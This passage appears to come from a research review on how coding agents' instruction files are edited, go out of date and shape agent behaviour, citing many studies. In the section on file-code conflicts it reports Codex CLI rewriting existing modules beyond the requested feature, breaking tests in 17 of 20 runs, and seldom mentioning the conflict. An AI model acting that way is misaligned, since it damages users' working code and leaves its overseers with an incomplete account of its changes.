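Judging by the commit histories, staleness and topic drift probably don't drive deletions, and effort explains only part of the pattern. The histories can't distinguish forgetting from early weeding, so Chakrabarti relies on an experiment that controlled whether agents could record and read the reasons for rules.

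### Reasons on 0.9% of rules or on a quarter of them

The forgetting explanation depends on how often files record reasons, and two studies differ widely on this. Chakrabarti finds that 0.9% of rules come with a reason. In Zarzycki's census, 26.0% of statements that order or permit something do.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a reason. Chakrabarti searched for set phrases such as "because" and "so that", while Zarzycki had a language model judge in context whether each statement gave a reason. The line "Never edit client.ts by hand: the build overwrites it" gives a reason, but a search for "because" would miss it.

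The studies also divide the text differently. Chakrabarti's program splits it into clauses and sentences, which separates a rule from an explanation in the next sentence. Zarzycki's statements can span several lines, so a rule and its explanation can stay together. The samples differ too. Zarzycki averages over projects, while Chakrabarti pools all rules, which gives long files more weight.

The 0.9% is best read as a minimum. The 26% depends on a model's judgement and may include explanations too vague to help anyone decide whether to delete the rule.

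Chakrabarti reports that files with at least one reason phrase are rewritten 33% less often than other files of the same size and age. Teams that write down reasons may also be more careful in other ways, so the reasons themselves may not cause the difference.

### One editor per file

To find out who changes instruction files, Shanto and colleagues examined 448 of them from 283 repositories, using 943 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. In all four formats, the median file had two recorded changes and one author. On average, a file's most active author made 96.2% of the changes for AGENTS.md, 91.0% for CLAUDE.md, 90.8% for .cursorrules and 88.5% for Copilot's files.

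These shares are high partly because the files have so few recorded changes. A file with a single recorded change necessarily has a top-author share of 100%, and 47.7% of the Copilot files had only one. Among the remaining Copilot files, the average share must have been about 78%, so one author still made most of the changes on average, but other authors contributed too.

AIDev also covers only pull requests that coding agents submitted. If a developer edits AGENTS.md and commits the change directly, it is missing from the data, so a file with one recorded author may well have other editors.

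Other samples show the same concentration. Sun and colleagues found that 95.8% of .cursorrules files had a single contributor, although only 68.5% of the repositories had a single maintainer. The file therefore usually had one editor even in projects with several maintainers. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in company repositories, AI configurations consisting of basic instructions and settings had an average of 1.0 to 1.5 contributors, while those that also included reusable commands or definitions of specialised agents had an average of 3.4.

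When only one person regularly edits a file, the knowledge behind its rules can be lost if that person leaves. If Chakrabarti is right that a rule's author is the person most likely to delete it, much of the pruning could stop too.

### Additions, deletions and what prompts them

Shanto and colleagues also counted the headings that the pull requests added and removed. Additions outnumber deletions in all 16 subject categories, and by about four to one overall (4,297 against 1,099). The ratio is lowest for descriptions of the project's domain and highest for sections on ownership, although the ownership sections had only seven changes. If the counts include pull requests that created a file, where every heading is new, the overall ratio exaggerates how much existing files grow.

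A second measure is the share of deleted lines. The median is zero for AGENTS.md and Copilot files, 1.4% for CLAUDE.md and 39.9% for .cursorrules. The .cursorrules format was already falling out of use, and some of those deletions may come from teams moving to newer files, but Shanto and colleagues don't test this.

The formats differ in what accompanies a change:

| Format | Most common kind of change | Share |
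|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | on its own, with no code change or agent failure nearby | 52.5% |
| CLAUDE.md | in the same pull request as code | 65.2% |
| .cursorrules | in the same pull request as code | 54.2% |
| Copilot instructions | within 14 days after an agent's pull request failed or drew heavy review | 48.2% |

The pattern for CLAUDE.md is encouraging, because a developer who edits the file together with the code can keep the two consistent. But the developer may only add a rule about the new feature and leave outdated rules in place.

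The Copilot figure looks like teams learning from their agents' mistakes, but it could also be partly coincidence. If agents open pull requests in a project every day, almost any edit will come within two weeks of a failed pull request. Shanto and colleagues treat these figures as associations, not as evidence of developers' motives.

### Why developers say they change rules

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, compared commit histories with developers' accounts. They collected 325 rules files from 83 open-source projects built with the AI code editors Cursor, Windsurf, Trae, Qoder or Kiro. Almost half the projects had a single contributor. The histories contained 1,540 changes to individual rules. Rules about business logic, folder structure and system architecture changed most often, which makes sense because much of their content describes the code.

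The researchers could determine a reason for only 511 of the changes. They then asked 99 practitioners what prompts them to modify their rules, and the answers looked very different:

| Reason for a change | Changes in the commits | Practitioners naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Covering new parts of the project or new features of the tool | 29.35% | not among the two most frequent answers |
| Adding background knowledge | 26.22% | not among the two most frequent answers |
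| Improving the wording or strategy | 17.6% | 63.64% |
| Correcting the AI's errors | 6.26% | 77.78% |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because one gives percentages of developers and the other gives percentages of changes. The survey allowed several answers, so a developer who adds background every week and corrects an error twice a year could tick both. Developers may also remember frustrating errors better than routine additions, as Cai and colleagues suggest.

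The commit analysis is also likely to miss corrections, because it counted a reason only if the commit message or the other files in the commit supported it. A rule about a new module is easy to classify because it usually arrives in the same commit as the module. But a correction often follows an exchange between developer and agent that leaves no trace in the repository, and the commit message may be only "update rules". The real share of corrections is probably well above 6%, though the study doesn't show by how much.

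Deletions are even harder to explain from the history. Of the 1,540 changes, 296 were deletions, and the researchers could explain only 26 of those (about 9%), compared with 39% of additions and modifications. Only nine changes counted as pruning, which means removing obsolete or redundant rules. A maintainer who later finds that a rule has gone will usually not learn why, and may add it again.

Developers added a rule in 22 of the 32 corrections that Cai and colleagues identified. In the survey, 48 of the 99 practitioners also said they build up their files by adding a rule when the AI makes a mistake. This practice is consistent with the growth that Chakrabarti measured and with Anthropic's advice on when to add to the file. The survey went to people who had edited rules files, and only about 5% of those invited gave a usable answer, so it may overrepresent developers with strong views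 about these files.

Cai and colleagues also examined whether projects follow a rule more closely after someone adds or changes it. For 160 rules, a language model compared up to five commits before the change with up to five after it. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. It was highest in the commit that changed the rule, at 76.03%, and fell to around 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterwards. The peak would be expected if developers often change the rule and the code together. The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the rule's effect on the agent from the effect of a developer who had just decided to do things differently.

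### Figures on untouched files that seem to clash

Estimates of how many files never change after creation range from under a fifth to almost three quarters. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of the instruction sets in popular, active projects were edited after creation. Xu and Wu report that 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories were never modified, but they are quoting a study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, and the original finding is narrower than the quotation suggests.

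The 441 private repositories belonged to 27 firms, but most contained little or no AI configuration. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could follow adoption over time in only 196 of them, from January 2025 to February 2026. The 73.8% covers settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents as well as instruction files. Just 38 repositories with an elaborate set-up contained more than half of all the files. A short command that does one job may never need an edit, and a file committed in January 2026 could have been edited only in the few weeks that remained.

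| Study | What it followed | Share with no later change |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together, in popular, active projects | 18.2% |
| Shanto and colleagues | files that appear in agents' pull requests | 40.4% with one recorded event |
| Cai and colleagues | rules files in 83 mostly small projects | 64% |
| Sun and colleagues | .cursorrules files, mostly in small projects | 67.3% |
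| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | all AI configuration files in company repositories | 73.8% |

The 40.4% are files with only one event in the agents' pull requests in AIDev. People may have edited them many times by other routes.

Zarzycki's figure for edits is the highest partly because it counts a change to either root file as a change to the whole set. Counted separately, 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files had more than one commit. Many CLAUDE.md files only point to AGENTS.md, so there is little reason to edit them. Popular projects also have more contributors and more code changes that might require an update. Newer files have also had less time to change. In late 2025, when the format was only months old, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found that half of the AGENTS.md files in their sample had never changed.

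Given these differences, the figures are compatible. Busy public projects usually edit their main instruction file at least once, while small projects and companies leave many of their configuration files unchanged. But edits don't necessarily mean that a file is being maintained. A team that adds a rule every month and never rereads the old ones counts as active in all of these studies.

An untouched file may still be useful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied open-source projects that had not used AI code editors before adopting coding agents. Code complexity rose by 53% in projects without committed AI configuration and by 27% in projects with it. The projects with configuration were more popular and more active, and some may have added it only after adopting agents, so the researchers present the difference as a hypothesis to test.

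Companies seldom remove the configuration; only 0.5% of the adopting repositories in the company study abandoned theirs. Automated workflows that call an agent, for instance to review each pull request, don't last nearly as long. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, estimate that 44% of public repositories with such workflows lose them within a year. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but a plausible reason is that people are more likely to notice a workflow that fails or costs too much than an old text file.

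A common dataset would make it easier to see how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of projects. In *GHAgentFiles* (September 2026), Cardoen, Mens and Decan published a collection of agent file histories from repositories at least a year old, which allows more time to see whether anyone maintains the files. The age limit leaves out new projects, where agents may be more common. Ogenrwot and colleagues, who dropped the age limit, found agent workflows in 7.9% of younger repositories and 2.6% of older ones.

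A file's commit history alone can't show whether an edit changed what agents did. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) proposes to link edits to agents' actions by reconstructing the exact instructions in force when an agent made each commit.

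## Checking the files against the code: how much is out of date

Commit histories show how often people edit instruction files, but not whether the text is true. Checking that means comparing the statements in a file with the project itself. Engineers who run servers and researchers who study software documentation have long made this kind of comparison.

### Drift in servers and in documentation

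Many companies describe their cloud servers in text files for tools such as Terraform. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers write down the state they want, and the tool compares it with the running system and makes any changes needed. Configuration drift begins when the system changes in some other way. An engineer may fix something by hand in an emergency, an automatic update may alter a setting, or a bug may leave a server half configured. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) reports from interviews at a large cloud provider that engineers tuning performance preferred clicking a button in a dashboard to deploying code for every trial. The file is then wrong unless someone copies the final setting back into it.

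Instruction files go out of date in much the same way. But Terraform files are written in a formal language, so a program can compare them with the running system. It can't check an instruction like "keep handlers small" that way. Terraform also treats the file as correct and changes the system to match, whereas either could be correct when AGENTS.md and the code conflict.

Some drift is harmless. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) sorts changes to cloud systems into four levels of risk. In a test on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, filtering by risk removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security. A similar ranking would make sense for instruction files, where a wrong deployment command can do more damage than an old function name.

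Documentation is the closer parallel because it is also prose that no compiler or test checks. To check a README, a program must first identify which words name functions or files, and then interpret the statements about them.

In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) automated only the search for names. Their program, DOCER, uses text patterns to pick out likely names and flags any that were in the code when the document was last updated but no longer are. Among 918 of the most popular GitHub projects, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference in their README or wiki, although only 3.9% of all references were outdated. The outdated references had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes a later version that runs on every pull request.

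### Two snapshots of 356 repositories

Treude and Baltes applied DOCER's text patterns, unchanged, to instruction files. They drew 356 repositories at random from a collection by Galster and colleagues, which gave them 612 files, and took the following steps:

1. They extracted 29,454 possible names from the current versions of the files.
2. They searched for each name in the code as it stood when the instruction file first appeared, leaving out READMEs and other instruction files.
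3. They searched for it again in the current code.
4. They counted a name as valid if both searches found it, and as stale if only the search of the older code did. They left out names that were missing from the older code.

The older code contained 18,048 of the names, of which 230 had since disappeared. These stale names came from 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. They included a function that dagu's developers had apparently renamed and a conversion script that no longer existed in mistral.rs.

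One of the two researchers then inspected 50 of the 230 flags. Of these, 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. Many of the false alarms were ordinary English words that had once happened to appear in the code.

False alarms make the estimate too high. If 64% of all the flags are genuine, about 147 of the 230 names are stale. The number of affected repositories is harder to correct, because a repository drops out of the count only if all its flags are false. At least half of the 82 flagged repositories had just one flag. If all of them had just one, and false alarms were spread evenly, the share of affected repositories would fall from 23.0% to about 15%. The true correction is probably smaller, since some repositories had several flags and one had 20. The 64% comes from a sample of only 50, so the genuine share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%.

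The method also misses some stale lines, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a team creates AGENTS.md in January, writes a function in February, mentions it in the file in March and deletes the function in April. The line is stale, but step 4 leaves it out because the January code didn't contain the function. Tan and colleagues' original version, which starts from the last update to the document, would catch this line. But it would miss a reference to a function deleted before that update, which Treude and Baltes's version can catch. The 23.0% and the 28.9% aren't directly comparable because of this difference and because READMEs have had many more years to go out of date.

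Nobody has measured how many lines the two-snapshot method misses, so it is unclear which bias is larger. Treude and Baltes treat 23.0% as a sign that the check works, not as a precise estimate.

### How 1.27% becomes 23.0%

The 230 stale names are only 1.27% of the 18,048. This sounds much less serious than 23.0% of repositories, but both figures describe the same data. An average repository in the sample has about 51 names that could go stale. If each had an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, the chance of finding at least one in an average repository would be

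1 − (1 − 0.0127)^51 ≈ 48%

The observed share is about half that, mainly because stale names cluster in certain repositories. The 82 affected repositories have an average of 2.8 stale names each, and the other 274 have none. Repositories also differ in how many names their files contain.

A developer looking up a single name can therefore nearly always trust the file. The 23.0% is more relevant to a team deciding whether to check its file, because an agent loads the whole file.

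### Paths that never existed and rules that were never true

Some lines are wrong from the start rather than out of date. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, looked for both kinds of error in 3,346 projects. The projects come from the same collection that Treude and Baltes used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Ghimire and Damian's program extracted 41,090 statements that name a file or folder from instruction files, and it couldn't find 2,182 of the paths (5.3%). In a review of 180 missing paths, 42% were real mistakes, and most of the others were examples or didn't refer to the repository. The estimated error rate is therefore 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for READMEs in the same projects. Ghimire and Damian regard the two rates as similar.

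In about 56% of the real errors, the line was already wrong when someone added it. Some of these lines named folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and others named files that seem to have been invented. Treude and Baltes's method excludes such lines by design. A check that runs when someone edits the instruction file would catch them, but one that runs only when the code changes might not.

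Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 paths that were correct at first. Developers later moved or deleted 1,151 of them (2.6%), and corrected or removed the matching line in 706 cases (61%). About 430 of these 706 corrections came in the same commit as the code change, so those lines were never wrong in any committed version. The remaining 720 or so of the 1,151 lines were stale for some time, and 445 of them (about 62%) were still in the files at the end of the study. A line that isn't corrected in the same commit as the code change is therefore more likely to stay than to be fixed, at least in the short term.

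Developers fixed 73% of these lines in AGENTS.md, 59% in CLAUDE.md and 43% in Copilot's files. Shanto and colleagues found that CLAUDE.md was the file developers most often changed together with code, so editing the two together evidently doesn't guarantee that developers will correct the old lines.

The study followed half of the paths for less than two months. About one path in a hundred became invalid each month. The median project names nine paths, so at this rate it would have to correct about one a year. Ghimire and Damian conclude that lines tend to go stale early, typically 20 days after someone writes them, but a study this short could hardly have observed slow decay.

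They also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. They confirmed that 33 of these (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The 18% is probably too low, because a check of 40 rules that had seemed to hold found violations in five. The checking program flagged only four rules as holding at first and being broken later.

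Many of the broken rules seem to describe a plan. One file prohibits MUI, a library of interface components, because the team is removing it. The code had 132 violations when the rule appeared and 74 at the end, so the team was making progress. Another project prohibits a data-format library in its business code and had 107 violations at both points. A program that deleted every rule the code contradicts would delete both rules, including the one the team was carrying out. Comparing dates can help distinguish a plan from a leftover rule, as with the print() line, but it can't show whether the team has since given up on the plan.

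### How far a program can check each kind of line

The kinds of decay differ in how much a program can find out about them.

| What goes out of date | What a program can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Names and paths | whether the function, file or folder still exists | whether it still does what the line describes |
| Commands | whether the script exists and runs | whether it is still the command the team wants |
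| Versions | whether the number matches the project's list of dependencies | whether advice written for the old version still applies |
| Architecture | whether one part of the code uses another | whether a broken rule is a plan or a leftover |
| Conventions | which style is more common in the code | which style the team prefers |
| Reasons that no longer apply | almost nothing, unless the file names something testable, such as a bug report | whether the rule is still worth having |

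Treude and Baltes point out that researchers have built checkers for installation instructions and architecture descriptions, but that nobody had yet tested them on instruction files. The main difficulty is turning prose into a test. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences containing rules about dependencies, but could turn only 176 into rules a program could check. The others often named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any particular folder.

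Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026) turns rules into checks that run while an agent works. In one example, the instruction file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, bans a particular compile command, and a program can watch for that command and block it. This tests whether the agent follows the rule, not whether the rule is still right, so the program would enforce an outdated ban as strictly as a current one.

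The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. Suppose a team bans a library function because of a bug, and the library's developers later fix the bug. The function still exists and the code still avoids it, so the file and the code agree. The reason for the ban no longer applies, but the surveys showed that most files don't record reasons.

### Stale lines with dates

Supabase, a company that makes database software, had a note in its repository that went out of date. The commit history shown with its *studio-best-practices* (2026) includes a change from March 30, 2026, co-authored by Claude, which added a note that agents should skip patterns for React 19 because the company's dashboard used version 18 of React, a library for building interfaces. The note was correct at the time, but it stayed in place for 13 days after the dashboard moved to React 19, according to Xu and Wu. It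 was in a skill file, which agents load only for certain tasks, so it did less harm than the same line would have done in CLAUDE.md.

Comparing the note with the project's dependency list would have exposed the error. The line in Codex CLI's AGENTS.md that was wrong for 24 days was about a deleted document. That kind of error is even easier to detect, provided the line gives the document's path.

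Maintainers eventually corrected both files. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, describe three lines that nobody had corrected:

| Project | Outdated line | Code moved | Later edits to the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, a code-analysis tool | a test command that names an old folder | July 14, 2026 | 2 |
| cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models | the location of an interface | February 2026 | 13 |
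| aghub | steps for adding a component in an old folder | March 2026 | 4 |

By the measures in the previous section, all three files count as maintained. Yet cog's file had 13 edits after the code moved, and none corrected the wrong path. The outdated lines also differ in how much they affect agents, which nearly always ran pyflow's old test command but never used cog's old path.

These cases don't show how long stale lines typically last. Xu and Wu report lines that maintainers had fixed, which favours short durations, while Mehtiyev and colleagues searched for lines that had survived, which favours long ones.

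### When two instruction files disagree

In aghub, a second instruction file already gave the new location. Comparing a project's instruction files can therefore reveal an outdated line even if no one checks the code.

Shanto and colleagues compared instruction files from the same repository by hand. They matched sections on the same subject in different files and drew 386 pairs at random. Two people independently judged whether an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed.

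| Relationship between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible information | 198 | 51.3% |
| Guidance that leads to different behaviour | 62 | 16.1% |
| Direct contradiction | 0 | 0% |

Dawarich, an open-source program that records where its user has been, has conflicting instructions for checking the formatting of JavaScript code. Its AGENTS.md specifies a tool called Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires a different one, Biome. Two colleagues who use different agents could therefore format the same code differently. An agent that loads both files, as Copilot does, gets both instructions.

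Shanto and colleagues found no contradictions, but they counted a pair of instructions as contradictory only if an agent couldn't follow both. Instructions to run Prettier and then Biome wouldn't count, because an agent can do both, even if the two tools might keep undoing each other's changes.

However, not all of the 16.1% is a problem. Half of the 386 pairs came from files for different folders or components, where different guidance may be correct. Some differences may also be deliberate adjustments for particular agents. The comparison doesn't show which section in a pair is newer or right, so someone still has to check both against the project.

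Differences in headings make it harder to keep the files consistent. In projects with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the two files cover almost the same subjects, with a median overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their headings overlap by only 0.27. A developer who updates "Running tests" in one file may not notice that "Test commands" in the other needs the same change. Projects whose CLAUDE.md only points to AGENTS.md avoid this problem.

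### Configuration smells

A "code smell" is a feature of code that often indicates a deeper problem. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to instruction files. They collected warnings from 14 online articles and guides, grouped them into six smells and searched the files of 100 popular projects for each one. Only nine files had none. A language model made the first selection for four of the smells, and one researcher checked its findings.

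| Smell | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | repeats style rules that automatic tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context Bloat | has 200 lines or more | 42 | no check needed |
| Skill Leakage | includes instructions for rare tasks | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init Fossilization | nobody has revised the generated first version | 24 | not checked |
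| Blind Reference | names a document without saying what it is for | 16 | 14 |

Most of these smells concern length or usefulness, so the 91 affected files aren't necessarily out of date. Lint Leakage can make a file go out of date, though. If AGENTS.md and the formatter's settings both specify a maximum line length, a team that changes the settings has to remember to update AGENTS.md too.

Dos Santos and colleagues counted every file with a single commit as a case of Init Fossilization. They didn't check whether a command had generated the file or whether any of its lines were wrong. They found that all 24 projects had further commits after the file appeared, two of them more than 1,500, which makes stale lines more likely but doesn't show that there are any.

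The contradictions are stronger evidence, because at least one of two incompatible instructions must be wrong. The file for inkline, a library of interface components, has an instruction to put components in packages/ui/components and, further down, another to create new ones in packages/components. One of these may be left over from an earlier layout.

About 13 of the 16 files with confirmed contradictions had 200 lines or more. Longer files have more pairs of rules that could conflict, since 20 rules form 190 pairs and 100 rules form 4,950. A maintainer who adds a rule to a long file is also less likely to reread all the others. Using a language model to look for conflicts saves some of that reading, but 12 of the 28 contradictions it reported in this study were false alarms.

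## Controlled experiments: how agents act on current and outdated files

A program can find a wrong path in an instruction file, but it can't show whether the path affects an agent's work. To find out, researchers run agents on the same task several times and change only the file. Most of these experiments used files the researchers assumed were correct. Their results are a baseline for the later experiments on outdated files.

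### Correct files rarely change whether a task succeeds

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without an instruction file. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent has to resolve a real GitHub issue by writing a change that passes the project's tests. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. On those 138 tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, while files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2%. On SWE-bench, agent-generated files lowered it by 0.5%. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

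Some summaries of this study are more negative. McMillan (2026), for example, writes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that the files tend to reduce success. Gloaguen and colleagues claimed this in an earlier version of their paper, but the latest version reports no significant change.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no effect on success in 288 runs on tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri estimated by simulation that it would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

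Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative than the pass rates. In four tasks where an agent failed only a few tests, Khatri attributes the failure to weak programming skill. In one of them, the agent built the whole optimisation that the task required but left in a bug that no fact in an instruction file would have fixed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They ran Claude Code on 58 SWE-bench tasks that it had solved in one or two of three trial attempts. It solved 50.0% of them without rules and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set of rules or three rule files picked at random from GitHub. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules makes the model work more carefully, whatever the rules are about.

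The evidence for this is weak. None of the seven rule sets was significantly better than no rules. The statistical case is that all seven beat the runs without rules, but Zhang and colleagues compared them all with the same 58 runs, so a baseline that was low by chance would make every set look better. That may well have happened. In their second experiment, Claude Code solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, and the best sets beat that figure by only 3.5 points.

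### Faster in one study, more expensive in another

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex redo 124 small pull requests with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 16.58%. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, found that generated files raised the cost of running the models by 20 to 23%, and that developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

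The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is about time and the other is about money. Most of the text an agent processes is text the model reads, and in the study by Lulla and colleagues the median total amount of text hardly changed. Some conflict remains, because GPT-5.2 in Codex used about 20% more text for reasoning when it had a developer's file, while the closely related model that Lulla and colleagues used wrote less. Lulla and colleagues chose only pull requests of at most 100 changed lines and only files that described the project's architecture and conventions, and either choice could explain the difference. They inspected 50 results for obviously incomplete work but didn't test whether the code was correct.

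Results from one of Khatri's projects suggest that an instruction file saves time when it gives the agent a fact that is slow to discover by trial and error. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run on average, compared with 3.7 times without it, and finished 23% sooner. The explanation is plausible, but the result comes from only five tasks and could be chance. By contrast, Gloaguen and colleagues found that repository overviews, which most generated files contain, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

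Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagree because a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or hopeless for another, so the effect appears on different tasks in each study. This can't explain much of the disagreement, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure task success, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Claude Code and Codex.

### How reliably agents follow a correct rule

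Agents can act on the files even when the files have no effect on success. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

McMillan measured compliance more directly, with a rule that a program could check. The rule required the comment "// @tracked" as the first line of every function that Claude Code wrote or changed. Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether a second file contradicted the rule. Agents never added the comment when they weren't given the rule.

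| What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule at the top, middle or bottom of a 250-line file | 67.7%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two files plus two in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| No contradiction, or a contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The figures on length don't support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, though agents may follow a single simple rule in a long file more reliably than a complicated one. Zhang and colleagues also didn't find any harm from adding rules, as success stayed between 59% and 67% with up to 50 of them.

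In this experiment, the contradicting rule had no measurable effect, so a team that adds a new rule to one file may not weaken the old rule it leaves in another.

Compliance depended far more on the task than on the file. It ranged from 45.1% when Claude Code reworked an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it wrote a single button. Within a session, the odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that followed a rule 80% of the time at first would follow it about 69% of the time ten functions later. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, and it was uneven, so it needs a separate test.

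Zhang and colleagues also compared kinds of rules by removing rules one at a time from a set of 18 and rerunning 35 tasks. The success rate fell noticeably when they removed any of three prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and rose when they removed any of four positive instructions, such as the one to follow the code style. The pattern disappears if only changes of more than ten points count. It may also depend on the benchmark, SWE-bench, which tests whether a bug is fixed. A rule that keeps the change narrow can help with that, while following the project's style takes effort without improving the score.

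### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu studied instruction files whose content was wrong. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The file specified conventions that differed from those the code consistently used. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of convention, such as whether to use print or logging for messages and whether to represent money as decimal fractions or whole cents. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions, so that some files specified print where the code used logging and others did the reverse. This kept a model's bias toward one convention from determining the result.

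Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added the feature to every project twice. They then did the same with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. Each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions, and a program classified the new code.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
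| Choices that matched the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the instruction file. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

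In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code's final reply named the conflict between the code and the file in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. A developer who reads these replies can at least learn that the file is wrong.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, in case the agent had changed them, and those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the file required plain text constants, so Codex CLI replaced a data type named Column that the tests import. An outdated line can therefore damage working code as well as the code an agent adds.

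Xu and Wu call the file the outdated source, but they don't describe any dates or commit history in the projects that would have shown the agents which source was older. The same project could equally belong to a team starting a migration, and then following the file would be right. The 90.1% figure is strong evidence of which source agents prefer, but it doesn't show that they choose badly when they can tell which source is out of date.

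### Is a wrong convention worse than none?

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found the same preference some months earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They wrote ten engineering rules into a file called STYLE.md and made the code contradict some or all of them. In all 39 trials, with three Claude models and a second agent program, the agents followed the file wherever it conflicted with the code.

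In some trials, the document described the better practice and the code showed the worse one. A competent programmer might follow the document in that case because its advice was better. So Mohammadi and colleagues also ran trials with the better practice in the code and the worse one in the document, and the agents still followed the document. They represented money as decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

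Another experiment compared a correct document, an incorrect one and no document. The existing code showed the better practice in all three cases.

| What the agent had besides the code | Choices of the better practice |
|---|---|
| A document that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No document | 33% |
| A document that required the worse practice | 0% |

These figures come from 3,385 choices, but each row covers only ten trials, and choices within a trial are similar. Still, every trial with a document gave the same result, so there is little doubt that the document had an effect.

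Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. The table supports this, but it also shows that deletion achieves little and that correcting the file is far more effective. With no file (the middle row), the agents wrote the worse form two thirds of the time, even though the surrounding code showed the better one.

The experiment also offers evidence about why agents prefer the file. Xu and Wu attribute the preference to the instruction hierarchy, which puts an automatically loaded file above tool output. But these programs don't load STYLE.md automatically. The tasks told the agents to reread it, so its text apparently reached the model as tool output, like the code, and the agents still followed it over the code every time. The instruction to reread it may have given it authority, or models may treat a written rule as a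 better guide to a team's wishes than existing code, however the rule reaches them. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the question open.

The success of Xu and Wu's extra sentence also doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a model that follows explicit instructions would obey the sentence under both.

### The one-sentence remedy during a migration

The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. It works in every project, and nobody has to find the stale line first. It had no visible drawback in the experiment, where the runs were slightly shorter and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 of them.

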